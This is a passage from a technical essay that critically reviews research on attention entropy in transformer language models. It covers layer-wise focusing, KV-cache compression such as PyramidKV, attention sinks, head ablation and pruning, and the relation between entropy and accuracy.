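The main evidence is a set of attention maps for a single question about several documents. Each map averages the attention of all heads in one of six layers of a LLaMA model (0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30). This average can become more focused in later layers even if individual heads do not, if the heads in an earlier layer attend to different tokens and those in a later layer all attend to the same one.

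Cai and colleagues show similar maps for two Mistral models in an appendix and take them as a sign that the pattern is universal. Agarwal and colleagues found only modest and often non-monotone falls in the Mistral family. The two studies used different prompts and combined heads differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

PyramidKV reduces the number of stored tokens by an equal amount from each layer to the next. If the average budget is $b$ tokens per layer, the top layer gets $b/\beta$ and the bottom layer gets $2b - b/\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the steepness. With $b = 64$ and the chosen $\beta$ of 20, the bottom layer keeps about 125 tokens and the top layer about three. Each head keeps the tokens that received the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt, and every layer also keeps those last tokens.

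The closest comparison for PyramidKV is SnapKV, an earlier method that selects tokens in a similar way but gives every layer the same budget. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, LLaMA-3-8B scored 41.46 with everything stored. With an average of 64 tokens stored per layer, it scored 34.76 with PyramidKV and 33.05 with SnapKV. At 2,048 tokens per layer, the allocation hardly mattered. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 41.63 with PyramidKV and 41.56 with SnapKV.

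One of the 16 datasets, TREC, accounts for 71% of PyramidKV's average gain over SnapKV at 64 tokens. TREC asks the model to classify questions after seeing a few examples, and PyramidKV scored 58.0 on it to SnapKV's 38.5. On the three multi-document datasets, which test the kind of task that suggested the pattern, PyramidKV did worse than SnapKV in LLaMA-3-8B and had mixed results in the other two models.

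Cai and colleagues also tested budgets based on measured concentration, with the same model and an average of 64 tokens:

| How the layers share the budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed linear decline (PyramidKV) | 34.76 |
| Fixed geometric decline | 34.36 |
| Fixed exponential decline | 34.23 |
| Equal budgets (SnapKV) | 33.05 |
| More for layers with higher entropy | 32.71 |
| More for layers with a higher Gini coefficient | 32.58 |

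A budget based on measured entropy did slightly worse than equal budgets. It should have done about as well as the pyramid if the pyramid worked because it matched the spread of attention. The Gini rule gives more memory to layers with more concentrated attention, roughly the opposite of the entropy rule, yet the two scores differ by only 0.13. Lower layers may need more memory for another reason, such as errors there affecting every later layer. The table covers only one model and one budget, so a better rule based on entropy is still possible.

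In *PyramidInfer*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that upper layers can work with fewer tokens, because they measured the effect on the model's output. In LLaMA 2-13B, which has 40 layers, they removed the least-attended keys and values from one layer at a time. Perplexity tended to rise less when the layer was deeper, and beyond layer 27 it stayed stable even with 80% removed. Their full method, which removes tokens from many layers together, cut the memory for keys and values by about 54% and raised output speed 2.2 times compared with a standard system.

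This shows that most tokens in a late layer aren't needed to predict text, at least when the other layers keep theirs. It doesn't show why the remaining tokens are enough. They might contain the answer or a summary of the text, or they might include a sink that the head needs to keep its output small.

### A fall from the first layer to the last

The argument from falling entropy to progressive focusing needs four premises. Entropy must fall from layer to layer, and it must fall because attention selects among tokens with content. The selected tokens must be the relevant ones. Attention that is narrow in a late layer must also draw on only a small part of the original text.

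A comparison of the first and last layers doesn't establish a steady decline. The following invented five-layer models all have the same overall fall of 80%:

| Entropy by layer (nats) | First to last | Second to last | Steps that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 | −80% | −75% | 4 of 4 |
| 4.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −80% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| 4.0, 0.5, 3.0, 0.6, 0.8 | −80% | +60% | 2 of 4 |

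Only the first model narrows progressively. The other two also pass the 30% threshold, but they do so because their first layer is broad. Llama-3.2-1B's 31% fall is compatible with the W-shaped curve that other researchers found in that model.

Agarwal and colleagues predicted that refinement would be "progressive rather than abrupt" in models whose heads can attend to the whole text. Pythia-12B is such a model, but they describe its attention as collapsing early, mixing in the middle layers and narrowing again late. A defender could answer that the overall fall is what matters, since evidence may arrive unevenly across layers, but that doesn't fit the prediction of progressive refinement. They also say that focusing increases from Pythia-410M to Pythia-12B, although their results table gives no percentage for the larger model. A figure caption describes focusing as strong in Llama-3.2-1B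 and weak in Pythia-410M, the reverse of the table.

The percentages are also hard to compare between models. If a layer starts with an effective number of $N$ tokens and its entropy falls by a fraction $r$, the new effective number is $N^{1-r}$. A fall of 31% therefore reduces an effective number of 50 tokens to about 15, but reduces 5 to about 3. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's entropy falls by 5%, so its last layer is about as broad as its first, but both could be broad or both could be narrow.

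Plotting every layer would settle most of these questions. Leaving the first layer out of the comparison, or counting how often the value falls from one layer to the next, would also distinguish a steady decline from a single drop.

### A growing sink

Even a steady decline need not involve any selection among ordinary tokens. Take a row of 100 tokens in which the first token is a sink and the other 99 share the remaining weight equally. If the sink's share rises from 0.2 in the first layer to 0.8 in the last, the entropy falls from

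$$0.50 + 0.8 \ln 99 = 4.18 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.50 + 0.2 \ln 99 = 1.42$$

nats, where 0.50 is the entropy of the split between the sink and the rest. This is a fall of 66%, yet in both layers the head treats all 99 ordinary tokens alike. A rise from 0.2 to 0.52 would be enough to pass the 30% threshold, and a rise to 0.93 would match Phi-2's fall of 86%.

Such a rise is plausible because the sink in GPT-2 grows after the first layers. *Geometric Scaling* counts every visible token, including the first, in its entropy formula, so its percentages could reflect a growing sink, selection among other tokens, or both.

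The problem is more explicit in PyramidKV, which equates the critical tokens in upper layers with attention sinks. Cai and colleagues believe that these tokens hold the information gathered from the text. The first token in a left-to-right model cannot hold that information. It can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows.

Cai and colleagues report that the heavily attended tokens also appear at regular intervals later in the text. Those tokens could hold summaries of what came before, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for line breaks in code. Long value vectors that change with the text would support this idea, while short, nearly constant ones would suggest sinks. When choosing which tokens to store, Cai and colleagues smooth the attention weights so that extreme scores don't distort the selection. This fits poorly with the idea that the highest scores mark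 the most informative tokens.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar shape in the deeper layers of LLaMA 2. A few keys consistently get high weights, while the others get low weights of similar size. This resembles the sink row, but a few important content tokens would produce the same shape.

One could reply that the sink grows because of elimination, with heads moving their weight to the sink when nothing relevant is left to attend to. This is reasonable given the no-op account of sinks, but low entropy in late layers would then often mean that a head has stopped contributing, not that it is attending to the decisive evidence.

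A shrinking attention sink can also hide selection, because total entropy may rise even while the remaining attention narrows. The weak falls in entropy in Mistral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are therefore not clear evidence against selection either.

### Hypotheses are not tokens

The elimination account treats a narrowing set of tokens as a narrowing set of hypotheses, or possible answers. But the tokens are the evidence that the model has seen, and it may need to attend to more of them to narrow down the answers.

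In the matching task, for example, a model could use a head that attends equally to all the outputs seen so far and lowers the probability of each. After five pairs, the head would attend to five outputs, leaving 15 possible answers, and after 15 pairs it would attend to 15, leaving five. Its attention entropy would rise from 1.61 to 2.71 nats while the uncertainty about the answer fell from 2.71 to 1.61 nats.

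The trained transformer may not work this way. Agarwal and colleagues show that queries are similar to many keys in the first layer but, by the last layer, mainly to keys that the researchers identify with the remaining possible answers. But a possible answer is one that hasn't yet appeared as an output. During training, a mask must also hide later outputs, or the model could copy them. The evidence has therefore already ruled out every output that the model can attend to, and it is unclear how attention to earlier tokens could settle on the possible answers.

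The plot also shows cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the query and key vectors. Attention weights depend on those lengths as well, so the plot doesn't show how much weight each token received.

Artificial tasks do at least make it possible to check whether attention narrows onto relevant evidence. In another of their tasks, the model reads 16 pairs of cues and targets and then has to recall the target for a given cue. Only one pair contains the answer, and the transformer recalled it with 100% accuracy. Measuring the attention weight on that pair in each layer would show whether attention narrows onto it. Ordinary text rarely allows this check, because many words may help predict the next one.

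*Geometric Scaling* includes an experiment closer to ordinary text. Each prompt contains up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how uncertain a Bayesian reader should be and compared this with each model's uncertainty. Every example is evidence, so a model that uses all eight may need broader attention than one that uses a single example, even though it should be more certain.

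Their main results from this experiment concern the models' predictions and internal vectors, not which examples received attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the main direction of variation in the last layer closely followed the calculated uncertainty (a rank correlation of 0.79), but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite it did not (0.03). Removing the equivalent direction from the value vectors in five layers of Pythia-410M changed the match between the model's uncertainty and the calculated values by less than 1%, so they concluded that this direction reflects the computation but does not perform it.

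The five models in this experiment allow a rough test of whether stronger focusing goes with better updating:

| Model | Fall in attention entropy | Average error in uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 | 86% | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31% | 0.36 |
| Pythia-410M | 82% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5% | 0.59 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has both the weakest focusing and the largest error, and Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that compression suppresses Bayesian updating. Among the other four models, the rank correlation between focusing and error is exactly zero. Four is too few to rule out a relationship, but the support for one comes entirely from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has an unusual design.

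### Mixing across layers

The vectors a late layer attends to already contain information from other tokens, so a head that puts all its weight on one position may still draw on much of the text.

A simplified calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose we could describe the vector at position $j$ by the shares that each original token contributed to it, and write these shares as $r_j$. If a head attends to position $j$ with weight $a_j$, its output has the shares $\sum_j a_j r_j$, and their entropy satisfies

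$$\sum_j a_j H(r_j) \;\le\; H\Bigl(\sum_j a_j r_j\Bigr) \;\le\; H(a) + \sum_j a_j H(r_j)$$

The lower bound is the average spread of the vectors the head reads. The attention entropy $H(a)$ appears only in the upper bound, where it limits how much spread this attention step can add to that average. If the head attends to a single position, $H(a)$ is 0 and the head's output has the same spread as the vector at that position.

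Attention entropy can stay at its minimum in every layer while each vector draws on a growing range of text. This happens in a 24-layer model where every head attends only to the previous token and each layer's output is half the old vector and half what the heads bring in. Attention entropy is 0 throughout, but each vector draws equally on two tokens after one layer, and on three tokens in proportions of 1, 2 and 1 after two layers. After 24 layers, the shares have an entropy of about 2.3 nats, equivalent to ten equally weighted tokens.

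Real networks are more complicated, because feed-forward networks transform vectors in ways that shares can't describe, and contributions from different tokens can cancel. A late layer could also attend to vectors that earlier layers had mixed very little. Still, narrow attention in a late layer isn't enough by itself to show that the model is using a small part of its input.

The choice of query position also matters, because the last position can contain information from the whole text, while early positions can't. *Geometric Scaling* describes its procedure in two ways. In one passage, it computes entropy only at the last token and averages over heads. In another, it averages over heads and all positions. These procedures can give very different falls in entropy, because a head may behave differently at the last token than it does elsewhere.

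The elimination account could still hold despite mixing, because a head that reads a single vector could be using the result of a long process of elimination if earlier layers stored it there. Mixing is the central claim of the gathering account. Cai and colleagues believe that upper layers need few tokens because those tokens already hold information from many others.

The two accounts therefore explain the same fall in entropy differently. Tokens lose attention either because the model is eliminating hypotheses and they no longer bear on the answer, or because it is gathering information and other positions now hold what they contributed. In the second case, narrow attention in the upper layers would be a sign that the model is using a lot of the text.

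## Whether concentration shows what the model uses

An attention row records how a head weighted the value vectors, but the model's prediction may not depend on that weighting. To find out, researchers have to change or remove the attention and see whether the output changes.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights don't faithfully explain a classifier's predictions, because altering the weights often made little difference to the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that such results don't fully rule out an explanatory role. Dangal and Shakya point out in their summary of the dispute that most of the evidence came from encoder models that classify texts, not from models that generate them.

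Changing the attention weights can have little effect for several reasons. If a head moves an amount $\varepsilon$ of weight from token $j$ to token $k$, its output changes by $\varepsilon(v_k - v_j)$, which is zero when the two value vectors are the same. If all the value vectors were identical, a row with all its weight on one token would produce the same output as a uniform row, although the first has the minimum entropy and the second the maximum. Other heads may supply the same information, or later layers may not use what the head adds. A model can therefore rely on a head's output without depending on how concentrated its attention is.

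### Removing broad heads

Chen and colleagues switched off small groups of heads in Qwen3-0.6B. They compared the four heads with consistently high entropy, the three with consistently low entropy, and four random sets of three or four heads. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the answers.

| Benchmark | All heads | Without four high-entropy heads | Without three low-entropy heads | Without a random set (range) |
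|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0–37.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2–14.5 |
| Planted facts in long texts | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0–84.0 |

Removing the high-entropy heads cut the mathematics scores by about 80% and MMLU by 64%, far more than removing any other set. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads are hubs that combine information from across the text.

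The pattern across tasks doesn't fit that conclusion very well. If the heads mainly gathered scattered evidence, losing them should hurt performance most on long texts. But prompts in the three worst-affected benchmarks averaged 78 to 117 tokens, while those in the other two averaged more than 3,000. Performance on mathematics may drop more because a solution takes many steps, and any of them can go wrong.

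The comparison also confounds entropy with depth. Three of the high-entropy heads are in layer 1 and the fourth is in layer 2. The random sets have the same number of heads from the same number of layers, but the layers differ, and no set includes more than one head from layer 1. One set includes three heads from layer 2, among them the high-entropy one, although Chen and colleagues say they excluded such heads. With that set removed, the model still scored 24 on MATH-500 and its GSM8K score didn't change. The collapse therefore probably depends on the three heads in layer 1, but they could matter because they attend broadly or because they are in an early layer.

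Other evidence suggests that models depend more on their early layers. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* compares removing whole layers from the bottom up and from the top down, always keeping the first and last. Removing early layers did more damage in all four models. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, removing four early layers lowered average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 0.648 to 0.334, while removing four late ones lowered it to 0.439. A fairer test of entropy in Qwen3-0.6B would therefore remove three narrower heads from layer 1 and one from layer 2.

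Chen and colleagues also trained models from scratch in which the two broadest (highest-entropy) heads in up to three layers repeated their attention step. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.02 to 1.02 points across three model sizes, with one training run per version.

They argue that repeated attention settles faster when tokens give themselves little weight, and that high entropy limits this self-weight. Their bound for the token at position $i$ is

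$$a_{ii} \le e^{-H_i/i}$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of its row. The bound is too loose to support the argument. For a uniform row of 100 tokens it allows a self-weight of up to 0.955, when the actual value is 0.01. A head that always attends to the first token has zero entropy, yet every later token gives itself no weight at all. By this argument, such a head should settle even faster than a broad one.

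*Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi et al., 2025) uses entropy for nearly the opposite purpose, to help decide which heads a model can do without. Its pruning method, HIES, combines a head's attention entropy with a gradient-based estimate of its importance. Chen and colleagues report that HIES kept performance stable while removing high-entropy heads, but they give this result little weight because, they say, HIES was tested only on sentiment classification.

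Choi and colleagues show head scores for four other tasks. Two involve judging whether a pair of sentences or questions means the same thing, one whether a sentence is grammatical, and one whether a passage answers a question. These tasks are still simpler than the mathematics problems because each needs only one label, so Chen and colleagues' objection partly stands.

The two studies also select heads differently. HIES combines gradients with entropy, so it can keep a broad head that strongly affects the output. In the 12-layer models that Choi and colleagues pruned, HIES removed heads from lower, middle and upper layers, while a version based on gradients alone removed them mainly from the lower layers. A broad head could therefore be unnecessary for sentence classification in one model but essential for arithmetic in another.

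### Removing sink heads

A head that gives most of its attention to a sink usually has low entropy. To test whether models need such heads, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* first switched off one head at a time in three models and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with a large share of its attention on the first token made little difference, while removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

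They then removed many high-scoring heads together. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and accuracy on GSM8K at a pruning ratio of 12.5%.

| Model | Multiple choice, before and after | Pruning ratio for multiple choice | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 12.5% | 0.392 → 0.263 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 12.5% | 0.861 → 0.317 |
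| Gemma-3-12B | 0.716 → 0.694 | 25% | 0.715 → 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.631 | 25% | 0.491 → 0.445 |

Accuracy drops only slightly on multiple-choice questions at the lower ratio, but on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, Qwen3-4B loses 63% of its accuracy. Small errors may add up over a long answer. If each of 100 steps had an extra 1% chance of failing, accuracy would fall by 63%.

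The choice of heads may also have contributed. The researchers measured each head's sink share on MMLU questions, at the first step of generating an answer. A head can be idle at that step but active in the middle of a calculation, just as BERT's direct-object head attends to a separator unless the current token is a noun. Even so, sink share was a better guide than two standard pruning criteria, the better of which left Qwen3-4B with a GSM8K accuracy of only 0.188.

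Depth could also explain part of this result, because sink heads are most common in deep layers, which can often be removed with little harm. In the layer-removal experiments, however, removing the layers with the largest average sink shares preserved more multiple-choice accuracy than removing layers from the top down in three of four models, including Gemma-3-4B (0.589 against 0.439). It preserved less in Llama-3.1-8B (0.390 against 0.426). Sink share therefore seems to provide some information beyond depth.

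A model can need its sink token even if it can work without some sink heads. Cunningham and Cirone's models collapsed when they lost their sinks, but after pruning, the remaining heads can still use the sink. For progressive focusing, pruning mainly shows that a model may hardly need some of its most concentrated heads, at least on multiple-choice questions.

### Changing the weights

Removing a head takes away everything it contributes, so removal can't isolate the effect of where the head attends. Dangal and Shakya instead changed the attention weights directly. They suspected that function tokens (articles, common prepositions and punctuation) relay context to later words. If so, they reasoned, more attention to them should improve predictions.

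They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token, in every head and layer. If function tokens held a share $f$ of a row's weight, their new share is

$$f' = \frac{f e^{\delta}}{1 - f + f e^{\delta}}$$

At the highest setting, $\delta = 2$, a share of 0.30 would become 0.76. Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved by measuring it at a distance of five tokens, where it rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B.

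Performance didn't improve significantly at any distance in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-3B it got worse, by up to 5.03 percentage points. OPT improved by 2.82 points at a distance of 15 tokens and worsened by 1.53 at 40, and there was almost no net effect across all distances. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects a computation that happens elsewhere.

The evidence for this is limited. The researchers didn't check whether attention also moved at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of improvement matters most, and they acknowledge that an attention sink could have absorbed the change there. They give figures on whether attention moved in OPT and Llama-3.2-1B, but not in GPT-2. Each Llama result comes from only two runs.

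The check is also hard to interpret. A rise of 16% to 24% is small for $\delta = 2$, unless function tokens already held most of the weight in the rows that dominate the average. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, equals the average weight on all tokens five positions back in an earlier experiment in the paper. The check may therefore have averaged over every token, in which case it doesn't show how much attention the function tokens gained.

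Even if attention moved as intended, the intervention raised the scores of all function tokens in all heads, whether or not a particular comma or preposition was useful. A model could depend on precise attention to one preposition and gain nothing from extra attention to twenty others. The experiment is evidence against a general benefit from attending to function tokens, but it doesn't test whether a head's existing choice of tokens matters.

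Two of their other experiments suggest that function tokens do matter. In OPT, replacing prepositions with line breaks lowered the probability of a target word more than replacing the same number of content words did, at 16 of 21 distances. GPT-2's predictions at 80 tokens worsened less when they inserted commas between neighbouring content words, as a rough substitute for clause boundaries, than when they inserted random content words (a fall of 0.007 against 0.029). But they inserted the random words at random places, so position could explain some of the difference.

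Dangal and Shakya reconcile these findings by arguing that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. But information in one token's vector can reach a later position only if some head attends to that token, or to another token that has already received the information. So attention is still necessary in their explanation, even if adding more of it doesn't help.

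Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models that lose attention faster with distance are worse at recalling facts. Each prompt gave four facts about people with invented names, and a model succeeded if it favoured the right name over the other three. At a distance of 10 tokens, OPT and Llama-3.2-1B succeeded about equally often (36.0% and 35.5%). At 80 tokens, OPT reached 84.0% and Llama 58.5%. They describe this as the opposite of what they would expect from the attention loss. But in their own measurements Llama loses more attention with distance, so the results for these two models fit the prediction. Two models are too few to establish the relationship either way.

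A different intervention lowers entropy itself. In parallel context encoding, a model processes pieces of a long context separately and then uses them together. Models trained on unbroken texts handle this poorly, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, found that their attention entropy was unusually high in this setting. Adding attention sinks or making the model select from the context lowered the entropy and narrowed the performance gap with ordinary encoding.

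This is better evidence than a correlation, but both methods change more than entropy. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, adding a sink that takes 70% of the weight lowers the entropy to about 2.7 nats, and so does keeping only 15 of the tokens with equal weight. The sink reduces how much the context contributes in total, while keeping only 15 tokens changes which parts of it contribute.

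These results needn't conflict with the finding that removing broad heads damages Qwen3-0.6B. Those heads are normally broad in that model, whereas parallel encoding makes attention broader than it was in training. Whether a given entropy value is harmful or useful may depend on the head and the setting.

### Predicting success from entropy

Researchers can also compare attention entropy with accuracy without changing either. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied tasks in which a model must track something exactly through a sequence of steps, such as the order of items after repeated swaps. GPT-4o solved 78% of the swap puzzles that needed 10 steps but 34% of those that needed 30.

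In five open models, the correlation between attention entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.68 to −0.74, so broader attention went with more mistakes. In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was −0.74 in the last quarter of the layers and −0.42 in early layers. We would expect this pattern if concentration in late layers helps a model find the right information.

The number of reasoning steps could produce the same pattern, because entropy rises and accuracy falls as the steps add up. The partial correlation removes the part of the relationship between entropy $H$ and accuracy $A$ that runs through the number of steps $d$, assuming linear relationships:

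$$r_{HA\cdot d} = \frac{r_{HA} - r_{Hd}\,r_{Ad}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Hd}^2)(1-r_{Ad}^2)}}$$

If entropy correlated with the number of steps at 0.85 and accuracy did so at −0.82, entropy and accuracy could correlate at −0.70, the product of the two, even if they had no other connection. Their partial correlation, controlling for the number of steps, would then be zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem but regard the stronger correlation in later layers as indirect evidence of a further link. That correlation could also be stronger because entropy in late layers correlates more strongly with the number of steps.

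Text length adds to the problem. Entropy rose by 0.023 to 0.031 bits per step, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues say that this exceeds the effect of a longer row once $t$, the row length in their bound, is above 50, but their comparison seems to assume about one token per step. If each step takes 30 tokens and the text is 1,000 tokens long, a head with perfectly even attention gains about 0.043 bits per step from length alone. Normalised entropy would help separate this effect from a real loss of concentration.

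By their own calculation, rising entropy accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model needs. They attribute the rest to falling attention on the tokens that hold the relevant state, but they didn't measure this independently. On that estimate, whether attention reaches the right tokens matters much more than how widely it spreads.

Sakai and colleagues used entropy to choose a layer for DoLa, which contrasts the final layer with an earlier one. They chose the earlier layer with either the highest or the lowest entropy. If concentration reliably marked the layers that matter for factual answers, one of these two choices should usually score higher. The table gives one of TruthfulQA's scores for questions with several correct answers.

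| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.6 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

The highest-entropy layer works better in three models, the lowest-entropy layer works better in two, and they tie in Mistral-7B. The difference is large only in LLaMA-7B. On FACTOR, a benchmark where the model picks the factually correct continuation of a text, the highest-entropy layer does better in eight of twelve comparisons and ties in two, but its lead is never more than 0.9 points. On TruthfulQA, all the contrastive methods do much better than ordinary decoding, so most of the gain there comes from contrasting layers at all rather than from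 the choice of layer.

Sakai and colleagues also tried using a single head to choose the layer. In LLaMA-7B, head 6 raised the TruthfulQA score to 38.4, compared with 36.8 for the average of all heads in the same test. But heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so head 6 in one layer has no particular relation to head 6 in the next. The best of 32 heads is also likely to beat the average partly by luck, although head 6 came first in three of five random samples of questions from the same benchmark.

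The scoring rule makes even a clear win difficult to interpret. For each plausible next token $x$, the method computes

$$\log \frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{earlier}}(x)}$$

where $q$ is the probability that a layer's output gives to $x$. A token that the earlier layer already favours therefore gets a lower score. The method can gain from a layer because its predictions are poor and worth subtracting, so the success of the lowest-entropy layer in LLaMA-7B doesn't show that its concentrated attention had found the facts.
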